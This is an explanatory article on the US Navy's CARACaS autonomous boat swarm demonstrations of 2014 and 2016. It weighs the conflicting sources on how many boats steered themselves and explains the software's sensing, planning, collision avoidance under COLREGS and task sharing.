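# CARACaS Autonomous Boat Swarms: The US Navy Demonstrations of 2014 and 2016

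## The two demonstrations and the boats that took part

CARACaS, short for Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing, is software that steers boats with no one at the controls. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) created it, and the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded its development into a kit that fits on small boats the Navy already owns. ONR publicized two demonstrations of these boats working as a group. In August 2014, up to 13 small craft escorted a ship on the James River in Virginia and surrounded a mock enemy. In September and October 2016, four boats patrolled a harbor-sized area of the lower Chesapeake Bay and followed vessels that entered it.

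An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat with nobody aboard at the controls. Software may steer it, or a person may steer it by radio, but it is autonomous only when software does. Much of the confusion about the 2014 demonstration comes from treating "unmanned" and "autonomous" as synonyms.

### The James River, August 2014

The first demonstration lasted two weeks and, according to the Associated Press's *Navy* (2014), took place near Fort Eustis in Newport News. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) made it public on 5 October with *The Future Is Now* (2014), a press release accompanied by a video. The Chief of Naval Research, the admiral who heads ONR, had asked for the exercise. According to JPL's *Autonomy and Situational Awareness for UMS*, he wanted to show that the software was mature and that several USVs could coordinate.

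That admiral, Matthew Klunder, told reporters that the exercise replicated a warship's passage through a strait such as Malacca or Hormuz, according to *US Navy to deploy armed, robotic patrol boats* (De Luce, 2014). In a narrow channel, a large ship has little room to turn away, and a small boat from the shore can reach it quickly.

Klunder cited the attack on the destroyer USS Cole more often than any other precedent. In October 2000, a small boat full of explosives blew up near the Cole off Yemen, killing 17 sailors and injuring 39. In ONR's release, Klunder called the attack one motive among others, though "front and center" in people's minds. He told the Associated Press that the systems on the James River would have prevented it. The exercise was a poor test of that claim because the Cole was refueling in port, whereas the ship on the James River was under way with its escort already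 around it.

The most detailed news reports on the 2014 run are Tucker (2014), *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment*, and Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats*. The ship moved down the river with the small boats around it. Navy staff call the ship being protected the high-value unit. A helicopter crew then saw a boat, playing the enemy, that seemed to be coming too close. They marked it as a "contact of interest" (a contact is any other vessel detected by a sensor or observer), and the escort was alerted.

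The small boats picked up the intruder on their own radar and infrared sensors and closed in on it. De Luce reported that eight boats had orders to investigate while five stayed to guard the ship, and the Associated Press also reported that up to eight broke away. The interceptors stayed close enough together to block the intruder's escape and its path to the ship. They flashed lights and played warnings over loudspeakers, and the ship moved clear. Some of the boats carried machine guns, but nobody fired.

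In its own release, ONR does not mention the helicopter. It says the boats sped into action when an enemy was detected, but does not specify who or what detected it. Two years later, in *Swarm 2*, the trade outlet Breaking Defense wrote that the 2014 boats had detected threats and reacted to them "without human intervention". The claim about detection is hard to reconcile with the helicopter crew's role.

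The fleet was more mixed than most reports suggest. De Luce described the patrol craft as 11-meter rigid-hulled inflatable boats, which have a solid hull with an inflatable tube around the top. Navy photographs from the river show at least three other kinds of boat: a seven-meter inflatable, a 27-foot harbor security boat from the Navy's research center at Carderock (photographed by Williams), and the High-Speed Maneuvering Surface Target, or HSMST, which matters a good deal for the boat count.

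An HSMST is a target boat that stands in for a small, fast attacker in large exercises. *Autonomous Swarms of High Speed Maneuvering Surface Vessels* (Halpin-Chan, Varahamurthy and Vanderhook, 2018) describes an eight-meter aluminum craft with two 200-horsepower outboard engines and a top speed above 46 knots, about 85 kilometers an hour. The paper says the boat can be controlled by a driver aboard, a portable remote-control unit or autonomy software.

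### The lower Chesapeake Bay, September and October 2016

ONR held the second demonstration in the lower Chesapeake Bay, not on the James River. A photograph by Williams (2016), in *Autonomous Swarmboats*, places part of it at Joint Expeditionary Base Little Creek-Fort Story in Virginia Beach. JPL calls the event USV Swarm II.

Sources disagree slightly about the dates of the 2016 demonstration. Inside Defense, a trade news service, gave 6 September to 3 October. The Office of Naval Research mentioned only October in its press release of 14 December, *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016). Williams took his photograph on 30 September, so the longer range fits better.

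Four USVs took part in the 2016 demonstration, and this count, unlike the one for 2014, is undisputed. All four carried CARACaS and steered themselves. ONR described the group as rigid-hulled inflatables "and other small boats", so they were probably not identical.

The mission had also changed. Commander Luis Molina, an ONR officer, contrasted the earlier work on protecting high-value ships with the new task, which he called harbor approach defense. The boats now had to cover a large, fixed area rather than hold position around a moving ship, and they had to keep the area covered after something drew one of them away. This was closer to the situation of the Cole, a ship in port, than anything in the published 2014 scenario.

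A run began with the four boats patrolling open water. When an unknown vessel entered the area, the boats' software selected one of them to approach it. That boat quickly moved in and classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious. Other boats could then help track and trail the vessel while the rest kept patrolling. Throughout the run, the boats sent status reports to a human supervisor, who watched from a distance and could step in.

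Robert Brizzolara, ONR's program manager, told reporters that some runs had two intruders. According to Breaking Defense's report of his account, one boat went to shadow the first intruder while three stayed on patrol, then a second boat went after the second intruder, leaving two on patrol. Published accounts of the 2016 runs end with boats watching the suspect vessel, and none describes an encirclement like the one that made the 2014 video famous.

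Breaking Defense called the 2016 trial less ambitious in some ways, with four boats guarding a fixed area instead of 13 guarding a moving ship, but found the software's behavior much more sophisticated. That seems right, and the contrast is greater if fewer than 13 boats steered themselves in 2014.

### In the loop and on the loop

Navy officials and reporters used two similar phrases to describe people's part in both trials. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot proceed until that person acts. The clearest example in 2014 was firing, because ONR's rules required a sailor supervising the mission to start any gunfire. A person is *on the loop* when the machine proceeds by itself unless that person intervenes. In 2016, a boat that had classified a vessel as suspicious would then trail it, and the supervisor had to act only to stop or correct the boat.

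The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a single decision. The same sailor can be on the loop for a boat's steering and in the loop for its gun, so a statement such as "there is always a human in the loop" means little unless we know which decision the speaker meant. De Luce quoted Klunder using those words in 2014, when he was talking about naming a target and destroying it, not about steering.

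### How many of the 13 boats steered themselves?

Published accounts of the boats in the 2014 demonstration disagree. Besides the release and the news reports, two short articles draw on different wording from ONR. *U.S. Navy Tests Robot Boat Swarm to Overwhelm Enemies* (Hsu, 2014) quotes Brizzolara directly, and the other article is a report by Baker for the website Naval Technology. There are also two Navy captions for pictures of HSMSTs. Kotara took one picture on 13 August. The other, which Federal News Network reproduced, is a frame from a video of 14 August.

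| Source | What it gives for the 2014 boats |
|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research, press release | Up to 13 boats, under "either autonomous or remote control"; no split between the two |
| Tucker, news report | All 13 uncrewed, with an unprecedented degree of autonomy |
| Associated Press, news report | Up to 13 uncrewed boats, of which up to eight "self-guided" ones swarmed the threat |
| Hsu, quoting Brizzolara | Five USVs operating together "with no humans on board" |
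| Baker, trade report | Five USVs, working among crewed and remote-controlled vessels; up to 13 in all |
| Williams, Navy caption, 12 August | Harbor security boat "operates autonomously"; up to 13 boats used CARACaS, autonomously or by remote control |
| Kotara, Navy caption, 13 August | Four "remotely operated" HSMSTs moving to blocking positions |
| Federal News Network, Navy caption, 14 August | Eight uncrewed HSMSTs moving to blocking positions; manner of control not given |

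Most of this is consistent if five boats steered themselves under CARACaS and people drove eight HSMSTs by remote control, but that is an inference that no published source states.

The numbers are suggestive because five and eight make 13, and De Luce gave the same split between the boats that stayed with the ship and the boats that went after the intruder. The captions suggest the same thing. Navy photographers wrote that the two kinds of inflatable and the harbor security boat operated "autonomously", while Kotara, working at the same event, used "remotely operated" for the target boats. Captions usually repeat stock sentences, so a difference in the one sentence that describes the pictured boat was probably deliberate.

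Other evidence about HSMSTs supports the inference too. JPL's *Fast Formation Control for Multiple Autonomous Seaborne Test Vehicles*, an account of a later project to put CARACaS on Navy target boats, explains that the boats ran mainly by remote control and needed one operator each. The project aimed to change that. In December 2018, Halpin-Chan and colleagues were still reporting results from trials of HSMSTs in formation, with safety operators for the initial tests. It would be odd to need such a project if eight HSMSTs had already swarmed under software control four years earlier.

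A separate, later trial adds weaker evidence. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory used its own software to run six target boats together at up to 35 knots. In the laboratory's press release, the program manager, Jim Horris, said that to the team's knowledge six autonomous vessels had never before swarmed "at tactically relevant speeds". The Navy branch that looks after the target boats was a partner in that trial and would presumably have known of an earlier swarm of eight. But a laboratory has its own reasons to announce a first, and Horris's statement could still be true if a slower group had swarmed in 2014.

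Baker counted crewed vessels among the 13, but the five boats and eight HSMSTs already add up to 13 without them. "As many as 13" is a maximum over two weeks, so the line-up may have changed from day to day. Brizzolara's phrase is also awkward, because the HSMSTs had nobody aboard either and a literal count of empty boats would be more than five. He may have meant only the boats that CARACaS steered. The caption of 14 August does not specify how the eight HSMSTs were controlled, so software may have driven them that day and people the day before.

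The Navy's statement that up to 13 boats *used* CARACaS does not necessarily mean that all 13 steered themselves. A boat can carry the kit, or exchange data with boats that do, while a person steers it. The same sentence in the captions also allows for remote control. Five is therefore the best-supported number of self-steering boats, and 13 is very unlikely, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

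If the inference is right, remotely driven boats did much, perhaps most, of the encirclement in the famous part of the video. Surrounding a moving vessel is harder than holding position around a friendly one. Each boat has to shift as the target turns, keep the gaps on either side small and avoid its neighbors, all at speed. Human drivers can manage this by watching and talking to one another. In that case, the footage of eight boats boxing in an intruder would show what people can do with remote controls, and the evidence for cooperation between autonomous boats would come from a smaller group that may have spent much of its time on escort.

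Even so, software probably did some of the intercepting. Breaking Defense reported that the 2014 version of CARACaS had two behaviors (programmed patterns of action), one for escorting a ship and one for going after a threat. JPL also described intercepting an intruder as part of the scenario that its software supported. Working among boats with human drivers poses its own difficulty, because the software must keep clear of them without knowing what the drivers plan to do.

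The number of people involved depends on the same question. *Naval Drones 'Swarm,' But Who Pulls The Trigger?* (Freedberg, 2014) quotes Klunder telling reporters that "we basically have one sailor overseeing the event". Popular Science reported this as one sailor controlling all 13 boats. One sailor could have overseen the event while eight other people drove target boats, but could not have controlled every boat alone if they did.

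### What the public record consists of

ONR's press releases are the best source for places, scenarios and official purposes, but ONR issued them to promote the program. The 2014 release credits the sensors and software with "giving naval warfighters a decisive edge" and allowing the Navy to overwhelm an adversary. The 2016 release attributes almost the same words to Molina, about a trial in which four boats patrolled a harbor approach and shadowed visitors. Because the wording barely changed between two quite different missions, it is weak evidence about either.

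The news reports add details that ONR left out, including the helicopter and the two-intruder runs. However, they are not fully independent of one another. The 2014 reports rely largely on what Klunder and Brizzolara told the press and on ONR's video and photographs, so the several that say 13 robotic boats took part are probably repeating a single claim. The people Tucker quotes on the exercise were speaking at a press briefing, although his account is in the present tense and reads like an eyewitness report.

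Photo captions are useful because each one links a type of boat to a date, a place and sometimes a manner of control, and the photographers had little reason to argue for a particular view. But a caption covers only one moment and cannot show what the other boats were doing.

*CARACaS Multi-Agent Maritime Autonomy for Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, a 2017 conference paper by JPL engineers Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues, is the most technical source on either trial. It covers the 2016 demonstration and can support claims about how the software worked that no press release could. Wolf and colleagues named the four behaviors the boats used (Patrol, Track, Inspect and Trail) and said that nobody had to assign tasks to the boats during a mission. They also built the system, so their account of how well it performed is not independent. The James River trial has no public paper of comparable detail,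 which is one reason its boat count is still uncertain.

Both events were also showcases. In Task & Purpose's *Automated Swarm Boats Are Next Up In Drone Warfare*, Lawrence Schuette, then ONR's acting director of research, said that the 2014 demonstration brought a lot of research together to show the Navy's senior leaders "the art of the possible". Such an event can show that something worked at least once, but it is a poor guide to how often it would fail. ONR's releases and the news reports on the James River do not give the number of runs, the number that failed or how often a person took over a boat. Halpin-Chan and colleagues gave a fuller account of the later work on target boats. They reported 38 scenarios, run at low, medium and high speed where applicable, including some changes of formation that the Navy had withheld from JPL's programmers so they could not prepare.

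## How a CARACaS boat senses, plans and steers

A boat running CARACaS repeats one cycle while under way. Its sensors detect nearby vessels and obstacles, a planner sets the next point to steer for, and a faster program chooses a heading and speed to get there without hitting anything. JPL and Navy engineers published most of the public detail on this cycle between 2008 and 2014. Their accounts fit the boats on the James River better than the four on the Chesapeake Bay, which ran a later version of the software.

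### The link to Mars rovers

Press coverage of the 2014 demonstration traced CARACaS to NASA's Mars rovers. Defense One's *Navy puts autonomous 'swarmboats' into action* (2014) reported that the technology "started with software used in NASA's Mars Rover". The Navy credited NASA's rover programs with only some of the components.

JPL's technical papers support the narrower wording. CARACaS draws on three older JPL programs, all written for space robots. The planner is CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning). Its designers conceived it for a robotic spacecraft that would schedule its own scientific observations, according to *Software for continuous replanning during execution*, a 2002 notice in Tech Briefs, NASA's magazine of new inventions. CAMPOUT, which combines behaviors, was meant for teams of robots preparing an outpost on Mars. In 2002, Spaceflight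 Now reported on two prototype rovers that used it to carry a beam together over rough ground on Earth. The project's system engineer, Terry Huntsberger, later helped create CARACaS. The third program, R4SA, handles real-time control. JPL developed it for "exploratory mobile robots on Mars", according to a 2009 notice in Tech Briefs.

None of this shows that the same software drove a rover across Mars. The closest documented link comes from Aghazarian (2009), one of R4SA's developers. R4SA's graphical interface was certified as ground support equipment for the two Mars Exploration Rovers that landed in January 2004, so engineers on Earth could use it with flight hardware. The rovers that NASA had sent to Mars by then lacked the autonomy for the teamwork CAMPOUT was built for, according to *Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems Engaged in Tightly Coupled Tasks*, whose algorithms extend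 CAMPOUT. On this evidence, the boats inherited software from JPL's Mars research, a looser connection than the press described.

Rover research also borrowed from the boats. JPL's *Autonomy and Perception for Uncrewed Sea Surface Vehicles* calls robot boats a useful analogue for future rovers, because both have to rely on onboard sensing with only sparse instructions from people far away.

The Navy wanted the software partly because of the limits of remote control, which Brizzolara described in the Office of Naval Research's magazine *Future Force* (2014). People steered the Navy's prototype USVs around traffic by watching video from the boat. This used a lot of radio bandwidth, kept the boat close to its controllers, and worked badly in poor weather, when the operators could see least. In 2004 Brizzolara started a program to move the steering decisions onto the boat. JPL worked on it with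 two companies, Spatial Integrated Systems and Daniel Wagner Associates, and with the Navy's Carderock center. By spring 2014, a few months before the James River demonstration, they had installed the system on eight types of USV and run it for more than 3,500 nautical miles on the water.

*Intelligent autonomy for unmanned surface and underwater vehicles* (Huntsberger and Woodward, 2011) describes a broader aim of building vehicles that could go on long, remote missions without detailed prior knowledge of the area, adapting to currents, channels and obstructions as they met them. The sensors a vehicle carried for its main job, such as mapping, would also be used to avoid hazards, which would save equipment.

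### From sensors to a list of contacts

The CARACaS sensor mast described in the Office of Naval Research article carries four instruments: a stereo pair of cameras, a camera head with an all-round view, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Different sensors miss different things, so combining them raises the chance of detecting a vessel and improves the estimate of where it is. The engineers bought sensors such as radar commercially, but JPL built the stereo cameras itself to get the range and processing speed a fast-moving boat needs.

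Stereo vision measures distance by comparing images from two cameras. A vessel appears at slightly different places in the left and right images, and the size of the shift gives the range. The shift shrinks with distance, so doubling the range roughly quadruples the error. Mounting the cameras farther apart reduces the error, which is why JPL used a wide bar. *Stereo vision–based navigation for autonomous surface vessels* (Huntsberger, Aghazarian and colleagues, 2010) describes this system, called Hammerhead. As far as Huntsberger and colleagues could tell from the published literature, it was the first fielded stereo system tailored to small, fast autonomous boats.

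Ordinary cameras are of little use at night. ONR asked JPL for a day-and-night version that paired color cameras with infrared ones, according to JPL's *USSV – Operations in Challenging Environments*. In spring 2014 the stereo infrared part was still in development.

The all-round cameras fed a separate program, SAVAnT. *360-degree visual detection and target tracking on an autonomous surface vehicle* (Wolf, Assad and colleagues, 2010) describes tests of the program on experimental Navy boats and covers two kinds of patrol. In one, a boat toured a large harbor and checked for vessels near a fixed asset on each pass. In the other, it circled the asset and intercepted vessels that approached. ONR's two demonstrations closely resemble these scenarios, so the missions were familiar by 2014, but having several boats carry them out together was new.

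A detection is a patch of image or a radar echo at one moment. Tracking software links successive detections of one vessel into a *track*, which has an identification number, an estimated position and velocity, and a measure of the uncertainty in those estimates. SAVAnT passed a track from one camera to the next as the vessel moved around the boat. According to Tech Briefs, it also kept vessels in its record after they left sensor range, so that a patrol boat could return and check whether they were still there.

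The tracks go into the boat's *world model*, the onboard record that the planning software consults. *Target trailing with safe navigation with colregs for maritime autonomous surface vehicles*, a JPL patent by Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues (2014), describes a sea trial in which a real boat followed a simulated submarine. The simulator sent sonar detections to the server that held the world model, and CARACaS could not distinguish them from detections of a real submarine. The rest of the system depends completely on this record, so the planner would also treat a false contact as real and would not account for a vessel missing from the record.

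### Repairing the mission plan

CASPER plans what the boat should do over the coming hours or days. Older planning software drew up a plan for a long period and produced the next one only after the machine had carried out the first. If something broke halfway through, a spacecraft might have to wait in a safe mode for the next plan.

CASPER instead keeps one plan and repairs it as conditions change. The 2002 Tech Briefs notice describes a three-step cycle. First, the software enters any change in the goals or the vehicle's state. Next, it projects the effects of that change through the rest of the plan to find conflicts, such as two activities that together need more of a resource than is available. Then it modifies the plan until no conflicts remain.

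Suppose a boat has to run three patrol legs and return with a fixed fuel reserve. A strong current makes it use more fuel than expected on the first leg, so the plan now projects that it will arrive home below its reserve. The planner might resolve this conflict by shortening the third leg and leaving the rest of the plan unchanged.

CASPER tries to meet as many goals as it can within the limits. It fixes conflicts one at a time and doesn't store earlier versions of the plan to go back to, which makes it quick enough for a small onboard computer, according to the 2008 Tech Briefs notice on CARACaS. With any such method, a series of local repairs can produce a plan that works but is worse than one made from scratch. JPL's *USSV – Autonomy For Littoral Combat Ship Missions* reports that the lab's engineers showed the system replanning a mission after a hardware fault.

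On a boat, CASPER produces a series of waypoints, which are positions for the boat to pass through in order. It sends them to R4SA once every several seconds. That is far too slow for dodging a vessel that has just appeared at close range, so the reactive software below CASPER does this instead.

### Combining behaviors

A boat usually has to run more than one behavior at once, such as following a vessel, staying clear of a buoy and giving way to a ferry. In the design that Tech Briefs described in 2008, each behavior recommends an action and CARACaS combines all the recommendations into a consensus. JPL aimed to find a "good enough" answer quickly, because searching every possible action would take far longer. The engineers also used formal methods to check the core behaviors, hoping to prevent the unplanned combinations that had troubled earlier robots of this type.

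If a buoy lies dead ahead, one behavior may call for passing to the left and another to the right, and a consensus that averages the two would steer the boat into the buoy. The JPL patent treats the choice between competing objectives as a central difficulty and ranks them, so that avoiding a collision can be mandatory while following the rules of the road is desirable but less critical. The motion planner handles this by ruling out dangerous headings and speeds before it compares the rest.

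According to the Office of Naval Research article, a CARACaS boat first combined three parallel behaviors on the water in 2011: going to a waypoint, complying with the collision regulations and avoiding collisions. Brizzolara wrote that autonomous control at low speed in calm conditions had looked feasible for some years, but that reacting quickly enough for a high-speed craft was much riskier. In his judgment, the 2011 test showed that a 12-meter class of boat could react quickly enough in a relatively complex situation.

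### Velocity obstacles

The motion planner works with velocities (combinations of speed and heading). Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues presented it in a 2014 journal article, *Safe Maritime Autonomous Navigation With COLREGS, Using Velocity Obstacles*. The same four engineers had already described the mathematics in a conference paper, *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles*.

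A *velocity obstacle* is the set of velocities for one's own boat that would lead to a collision if the other vessel held its present course and speed. To find it, the planner first enlarges the other vessel by the size of its own boat, so that it can treat its own boat as a point. It then looks at the *relative velocity*, which is its own velocity minus the other vessel's. A line from the boat in that direction shows how the boat would appear to move to somebody standing on the other vessel. If the line hits the enlarged vessel, a collision is coming. In symbols, with $p_A$ the boat's position and $v_A$ and $v_B$ the velocities of the boat and the contact:

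$$VO = \{\, v_A : \text{the ray from } p_A \text{ along } v_A - v_B \text{ meets the enlarged contact} \,\}$$

All the relative velocities that would make the boat hit the enlarged contact form a cone with its tip at the boat. Shifting that cone by the contact's velocity gives the set of the boat's own velocities that are forbidden.

In an illustrative case, a boat heads north at 10 meters per second, about 19 knots, and must stay at least 50 meters from a contact heading west at the same speed. The contact is 300 meters east and 300 meters north of the boat, so they are 424 meters apart. The boat's velocity relative to the contact is 14.1 meters per second northeast, straight at the contact, and they will meet in 30 seconds. The half-angle of the forbidden cone is arcsin(50/424), or about 6.8 degrees, and the boat must turn its relative velocity by more than that to be safe.

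| Boat's choice | Relative velocity off the line to the contact | Closest approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold north at 10 m/s | 0° | 0 m | Collision |
| Turn to heading 030 | 15° | 110 m | Passes astern of the contact |
| Turn to heading 330 | 15° | 110 m | Passes ahead of the contact |
| Hold north, slow to 5 m/s | 18° | 134 m | Passes astern of the contact |

In this geometry, the relative velocity rotates by half the angle of the boat's turn. The boat therefore has to turn at least 13.5 degrees to leave the cone, and the 30-degree turn to heading 030 is more than enough.

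The method is fast because it assumes constant velocities, so a single check for each possible maneuver covers the whole future. Predicting both vessels' positions one second ahead, then two, and checking for a collision each time would take many calculations per maneuver. JPL's program tested a grid of 32 by 128 speeds and headings, 4,096 combinations, in about a millisecond on a small embedded computer. Each extra contact adds another cone, and the work grows in proportion. Kuwata and colleagues reported that the program still ran in real time with 20 or more moving hazards.

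Estimates of another vessel's velocity are never exact, so the planner widens each cone by an allowance for error. It never accepts a velocity in the original cone, but it may use one from the added margin if the alternatives are worse. Every velocity still available gets a cost, which the planner tries to minimize:

$$J = \frac{w_\tau}{\tau} + w_v \,\lVert v_{ref} - v \rVert$$

Here $\tau$ is the time until a collision and $v_{ref}$ is the velocity that would take the boat toward its waypoint. The weights $w_\tau$ and $w_v$ set how much each factor counts. A velocity scores worse if it leads toward danger soon or takes the boat far from its waypoint. Within the safety margin the planner lowers $w_\tau$, which makes the margin a preference rather than a strict limit. The planner sends the velocity with the best score to the boat's controller, which works the steering and engines, and starts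 again a second later.

### Following the rules of the road

In the worked case, the turns to 030 and 330 give the same clearance. A sailor would still reject the turn to 330, because it cuts across the bow of a vessel coming from the right. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, known as COLREGS, require a power-driven vessel to give way to another crossing from its starboard side. The other vessel's driver is meant to hold course and relies on the first vessel to keep clear.

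The JPL planner covers three kinds of encounter between power-driven vessels: crossing, meeting head-on and overtaking. It applies the rules in stages. For each contact, it first calculates the time to the closest point of approach,

$$t_{CPA} = \frac{(p_B - p_A)\cdot(v_A - v_B)}{\lVert v_A - v_B \rVert^2}$$

and how far apart the vessels will then be. If the approach is distant or a long way off in time, no rule applies. Otherwise the program compares the two vessels' headings and positions with preset thresholds to identify the encounter. These checks have to include speed as well as position, because two pairs of boats in the same places may be on a collision course in one case and not in the other.

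Once the planner has identified the encounter, it removes more velocities from the grid. For a head-on meeting, an overtaking maneuver or a contact crossing from the right, it rejects every velocity that would take the boat past with the contact on its right. In the example, that eliminates 330 and leaves 030. COLREGS do not specify a side for overtaking, so the team coded what they took to be common practice, which is to pass on the right.

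If a contact crosses from the left, the other vessel must give way, and the planner applies no rule. But the velocity obstacle remains in force, so the boat will still avoid a vessel that fails to give way.

Sensor noise can push an encounter back and forth across the threshold for applying a rule, and a boat that switched maneuvers every second would be hard for human drivers to predict. The program therefore keeps applying a rule for a set number of cycles after its conditions were last met.

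### The single-boat navigation tests

In the conference paper, Kuwata and colleagues tested the planner on a boat called PowerVent, running it at 5 to 12 knots against an 11-meter inflatable with a human driver. In one head-on run, the driver held course and PowerVent turned right, as the rules call for both vessels to do, although steering left would have been more efficient. In another head-on run, with the waypoint to the left and enough distance to spare, PowerVent passed on the left. In a third encounter, the inflatable crossed from the left and failed to give way, and PowerVent made an emergency maneuver when the two came close.

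The journal paper extended this to encounters with up to four vessels, and the same team's patent describes the set-up. The autonomous boat had to reach a waypoint about 1,000 meters ahead at 8 knots, a run of roughly four minutes, while a 12-meter craft and two seven-meter inflatables got in its way. None of the vessels radioed what they were doing, so the boat had to rely on its stereo cameras. The team set the thresholds for the rules using simulation, sea trials and comments from the boat drivers.

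In one scenario the boat met two vessels head-on and then a third crossing from the right. It turned to starboard, turned further to clear the third vessel, and went on to its waypoint. In a second scenario it met an oncoming boat while overtaking another, then met a vessel from the right, and avoided all three. Kuwata and colleagues believed this was the first on-water demonstration of autonomous maneuvers under COLREGS "without explicit intervehicle communication". That qualification is important because other researchers had already tested autonomous craft under these rules.

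The runs also exposed weaknesses in sensing. In both scenarios the 12-meter craft was visible in the camera images before the tracking software detected it. A distant inflatable appeared to move so slowly that the planner treated it as stationary and applied no rule until it came nearer. Late in the second scenario, the boat meandered because the tracker had mistaken the vessel the boat was overtaking for an oncoming one. The engineers expected extra side-facing cameras to help.

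PowerVent also trailed a simulated submarine in tests, a task relevant to the 2016 boats' job of following a suspect vessel. A person steered the simulated submarine through sharp turns and changes of speed, and took it under a buoy to force the boat to go around. Kuwata and colleagues reported that the person never managed to shake off the boat. Their method assumed that the boat was at least slightly faster and more maneuverable than its target. According to Tech Briefs, the target could be any naval vessel, although the program was aimed at submarines.

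These tests are good evidence, much better than a video, that the method works on the water with real sensors. They are weaker evidence that it works reliably, because the team presented selected runs without a failure rate and the boats travelled at only 8 or 12 knots, a fraction of the speed a fast interception would need.

### What the boat decides alone, and where it can fail

People set the mission, and CARACaS chooses the route, the speed and the way around other vessels without anyone approving each turn. A person can override a command, but CARACaS issues a new one every second, so a supervisor who checked them all would effectively be driving the boat.

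The most basic danger is a vessel that the sensors miss, because the planner can avoid only what is in its record. Fog, rain and glare degrade camera images, and waves hide small boats and shake the cameras. JPL's *Algorithm for Advanced CDAS for USV Autonomy* lists poor visibility, rough seas, high speeds and half-submerged objects as hard cases for further work, along with crowded coasts and rivers, which would include the James.

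Contacts can also change course or speed. In the worked example, if the other vessel halves its speed just as the boat turns to 030, the expected clearance drops from 110 meters to about 30, which is inside the 50-meter limit. The planner can correct for this only after the tracker has detected the change. Kuwata and colleagues justified assuming constant velocity by arguing that the program replans much faster than boats maneuver. By their figures, though, it replans once a second and boats can turn at up to about 30 degrees a second, so replanning is not much faster than the tightest turns. The calculation takes milliseconds and could run more often, but that would help only if the sensors supplied new estimates as quickly.

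High speed makes both problems worse. If two boats approach head-on at 8 knots each, the gap closes at about 8 meters per second, so a detection at 300 meters leaves 36 seconds to act. At 35 knots each, it leaves about eight seconds.

The planner assumes that all traffic consists of similar power-driven vessels, but COLREGS give different priorities to sailing boats and other special cases. In spring 2014, work still to be done, according to the Office of Naval Research, included reading the lights and signal shapes that identify such vessels.

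During an interception, a boat blocking an intruder has to hold its position in front of it. The planner, however, prioritizes keeping a safe distance, and under the rules of the road it gives way to a vessel approaching from the right. In the runs that Kuwata and colleagues describe, the boat avoids traffic or follows a target at a distance, but never has to block another vessel.

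## How the boats divided work among themselves

Boats can divide work only if their records of the surrounding traffic agree. In both trials the boats exchanged data to build a *shared world model*, a common record of the team's boats, the contacts and, by 2016, the tasks. In 2014 each boat used that record to choose its own action. In 2016 the software also allocated jobs across the whole group.

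### One picture from several boats

Sharing sensor data helps because every boat has blind spots. The escorted ship may hide an intruder from the boats on its far side while a boat on the near side can detect the intruder by radar. A second viewpoint also improves the position estimate, because a camera measures direction better than distance and a boat looking from the side can correct another boat's error in range. JPL has since worked on analyzing distant vessels from several boats' viewpoints at once.

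*First-of-a-Kind Anti-swarm Technology Protects U.S. Navy Ships* (Anderson, 2014), an article in the Navy's CHIPS magazine, lists "distributed, fast, low-bandwidth fusion" of the boats' information, which means combining separate reports into one picture, among the technologies behind the James River trial. Breaking Defense reported that ONR designed the boats to use as little bandwidth as possible when communicating with each other and with people. The boats probably exchanged tracks, which take only a few numbers each, instead of video.

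The hard part is working out which reports describe the same vessel, because two boats never place it in exactly the same position. Their range estimates differ, and a compass error of two degrees shifts the reported position of a vessel 1,000 meters away by about 35 meters. The reports may also be a second or two apart, and a vessel moving at 10 meters per second covers 20 meters in two seconds.

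A standard test, given here as an illustration and not as CARACaS's own method, compares the distance between two reported positions with the errors that the boats expect:

$$D^2 = \frac{d^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the reports, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the two boats' typical errors in each direction. If both errors are 15 meters and the software accepts a match whenever $D^2$ is below 9.21, it will correctly match 99% of pairs of reports on a single vessel. That cutoff corresponds to 64 meters, so the software treats reports 40 meters apart as one vessel and reports 90 meters apart as two.

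Two separate vessels 50 meters apart would usually pass the test as well, and the software would record them as one. Tightening the cutoff to 40 meters reduces that risk, but the software would then record a single vessel as two about one time in six. Comparing speeds and headings over several seconds helps, though vessels traveling close together remain hard to tell apart.

Counting one vessel twice or recording two vessels as one matters more once boats use the record to divide work. A vessel counted twice can be assigned two boats when one would do, and if two vessels are recorded as one, one of them may be assigned none. Breaking Defense compared the double-counting error to a drunk man's vision and considered the 2014 data sharing a feat in itself.

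### Individual reaction in 2014

In 2014, the boats pooled their sensor data and then each chose its own course of action, Breaking Defense reported in 2016 after a briefing by Brizzolara. A boat could either escort the ship or go after a threat, which Breaking Defense called "attack". Because every boat ran the same program on the same pooled data, they tended to make the same choice. They might all chase one vessel and leave the ship open to another attacker. Breaking Defense compared this to small children playing soccer, who all run after the ball and leave the goal unguarded.

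Smithsonian magazine's *Who Needs a Driver?* reports that each boat calculates its own route and uses radar to keep track of the others. According to Anderson, Brizzolara told reporters that the boats operated both independently and collectively, avoiding one another as they closed in to encircle a threat.

Simple rules can produce an encirclement. If every boat steers for the widest gap around the intruder and keeps at least 30 meters from its neighbors, boats arriving from the same side will spread around the intruder without being assigned positions. Brizzolara may have meant something like this when he said, as Tucker quotes him, "we've designed team behaviors". Such rules coordinate the boats in a maneuver but do not determine how many should take part.

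Robohub's *Who goes where?* (2014) distinguishes robot swarms, whose members follow simple rules based on their neighbors, from teams, whose members plan and share out tasks. The 2014 boats fell between the two, because each could plan its own route well but the group had no joint plan. Klunder insisted that the software was well beyond the behavior of bees.

According to reports from 2014, five boats stayed with the ship while eight went toward another vessel. If each boat reacted alone, something else must have kept the five in place, most likely that people had divided the roles beforehand. De Luce wrote that the eight had orders to investigate.

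In a Navy photo caption that Anderson reproduces, different kinds of boat also have different jobs. The inflatable in the foreground escorts the ship autonomously while HSMSTs behind it "simulate blocking access to a port facility". A port is an odd detail for a ship under way on a river, so the picture may come from a different scenario. Still, if people drove the HSMSTs by remote control, as the evidence on the boat count suggests, people also decided which boats would escort and which would intercept.

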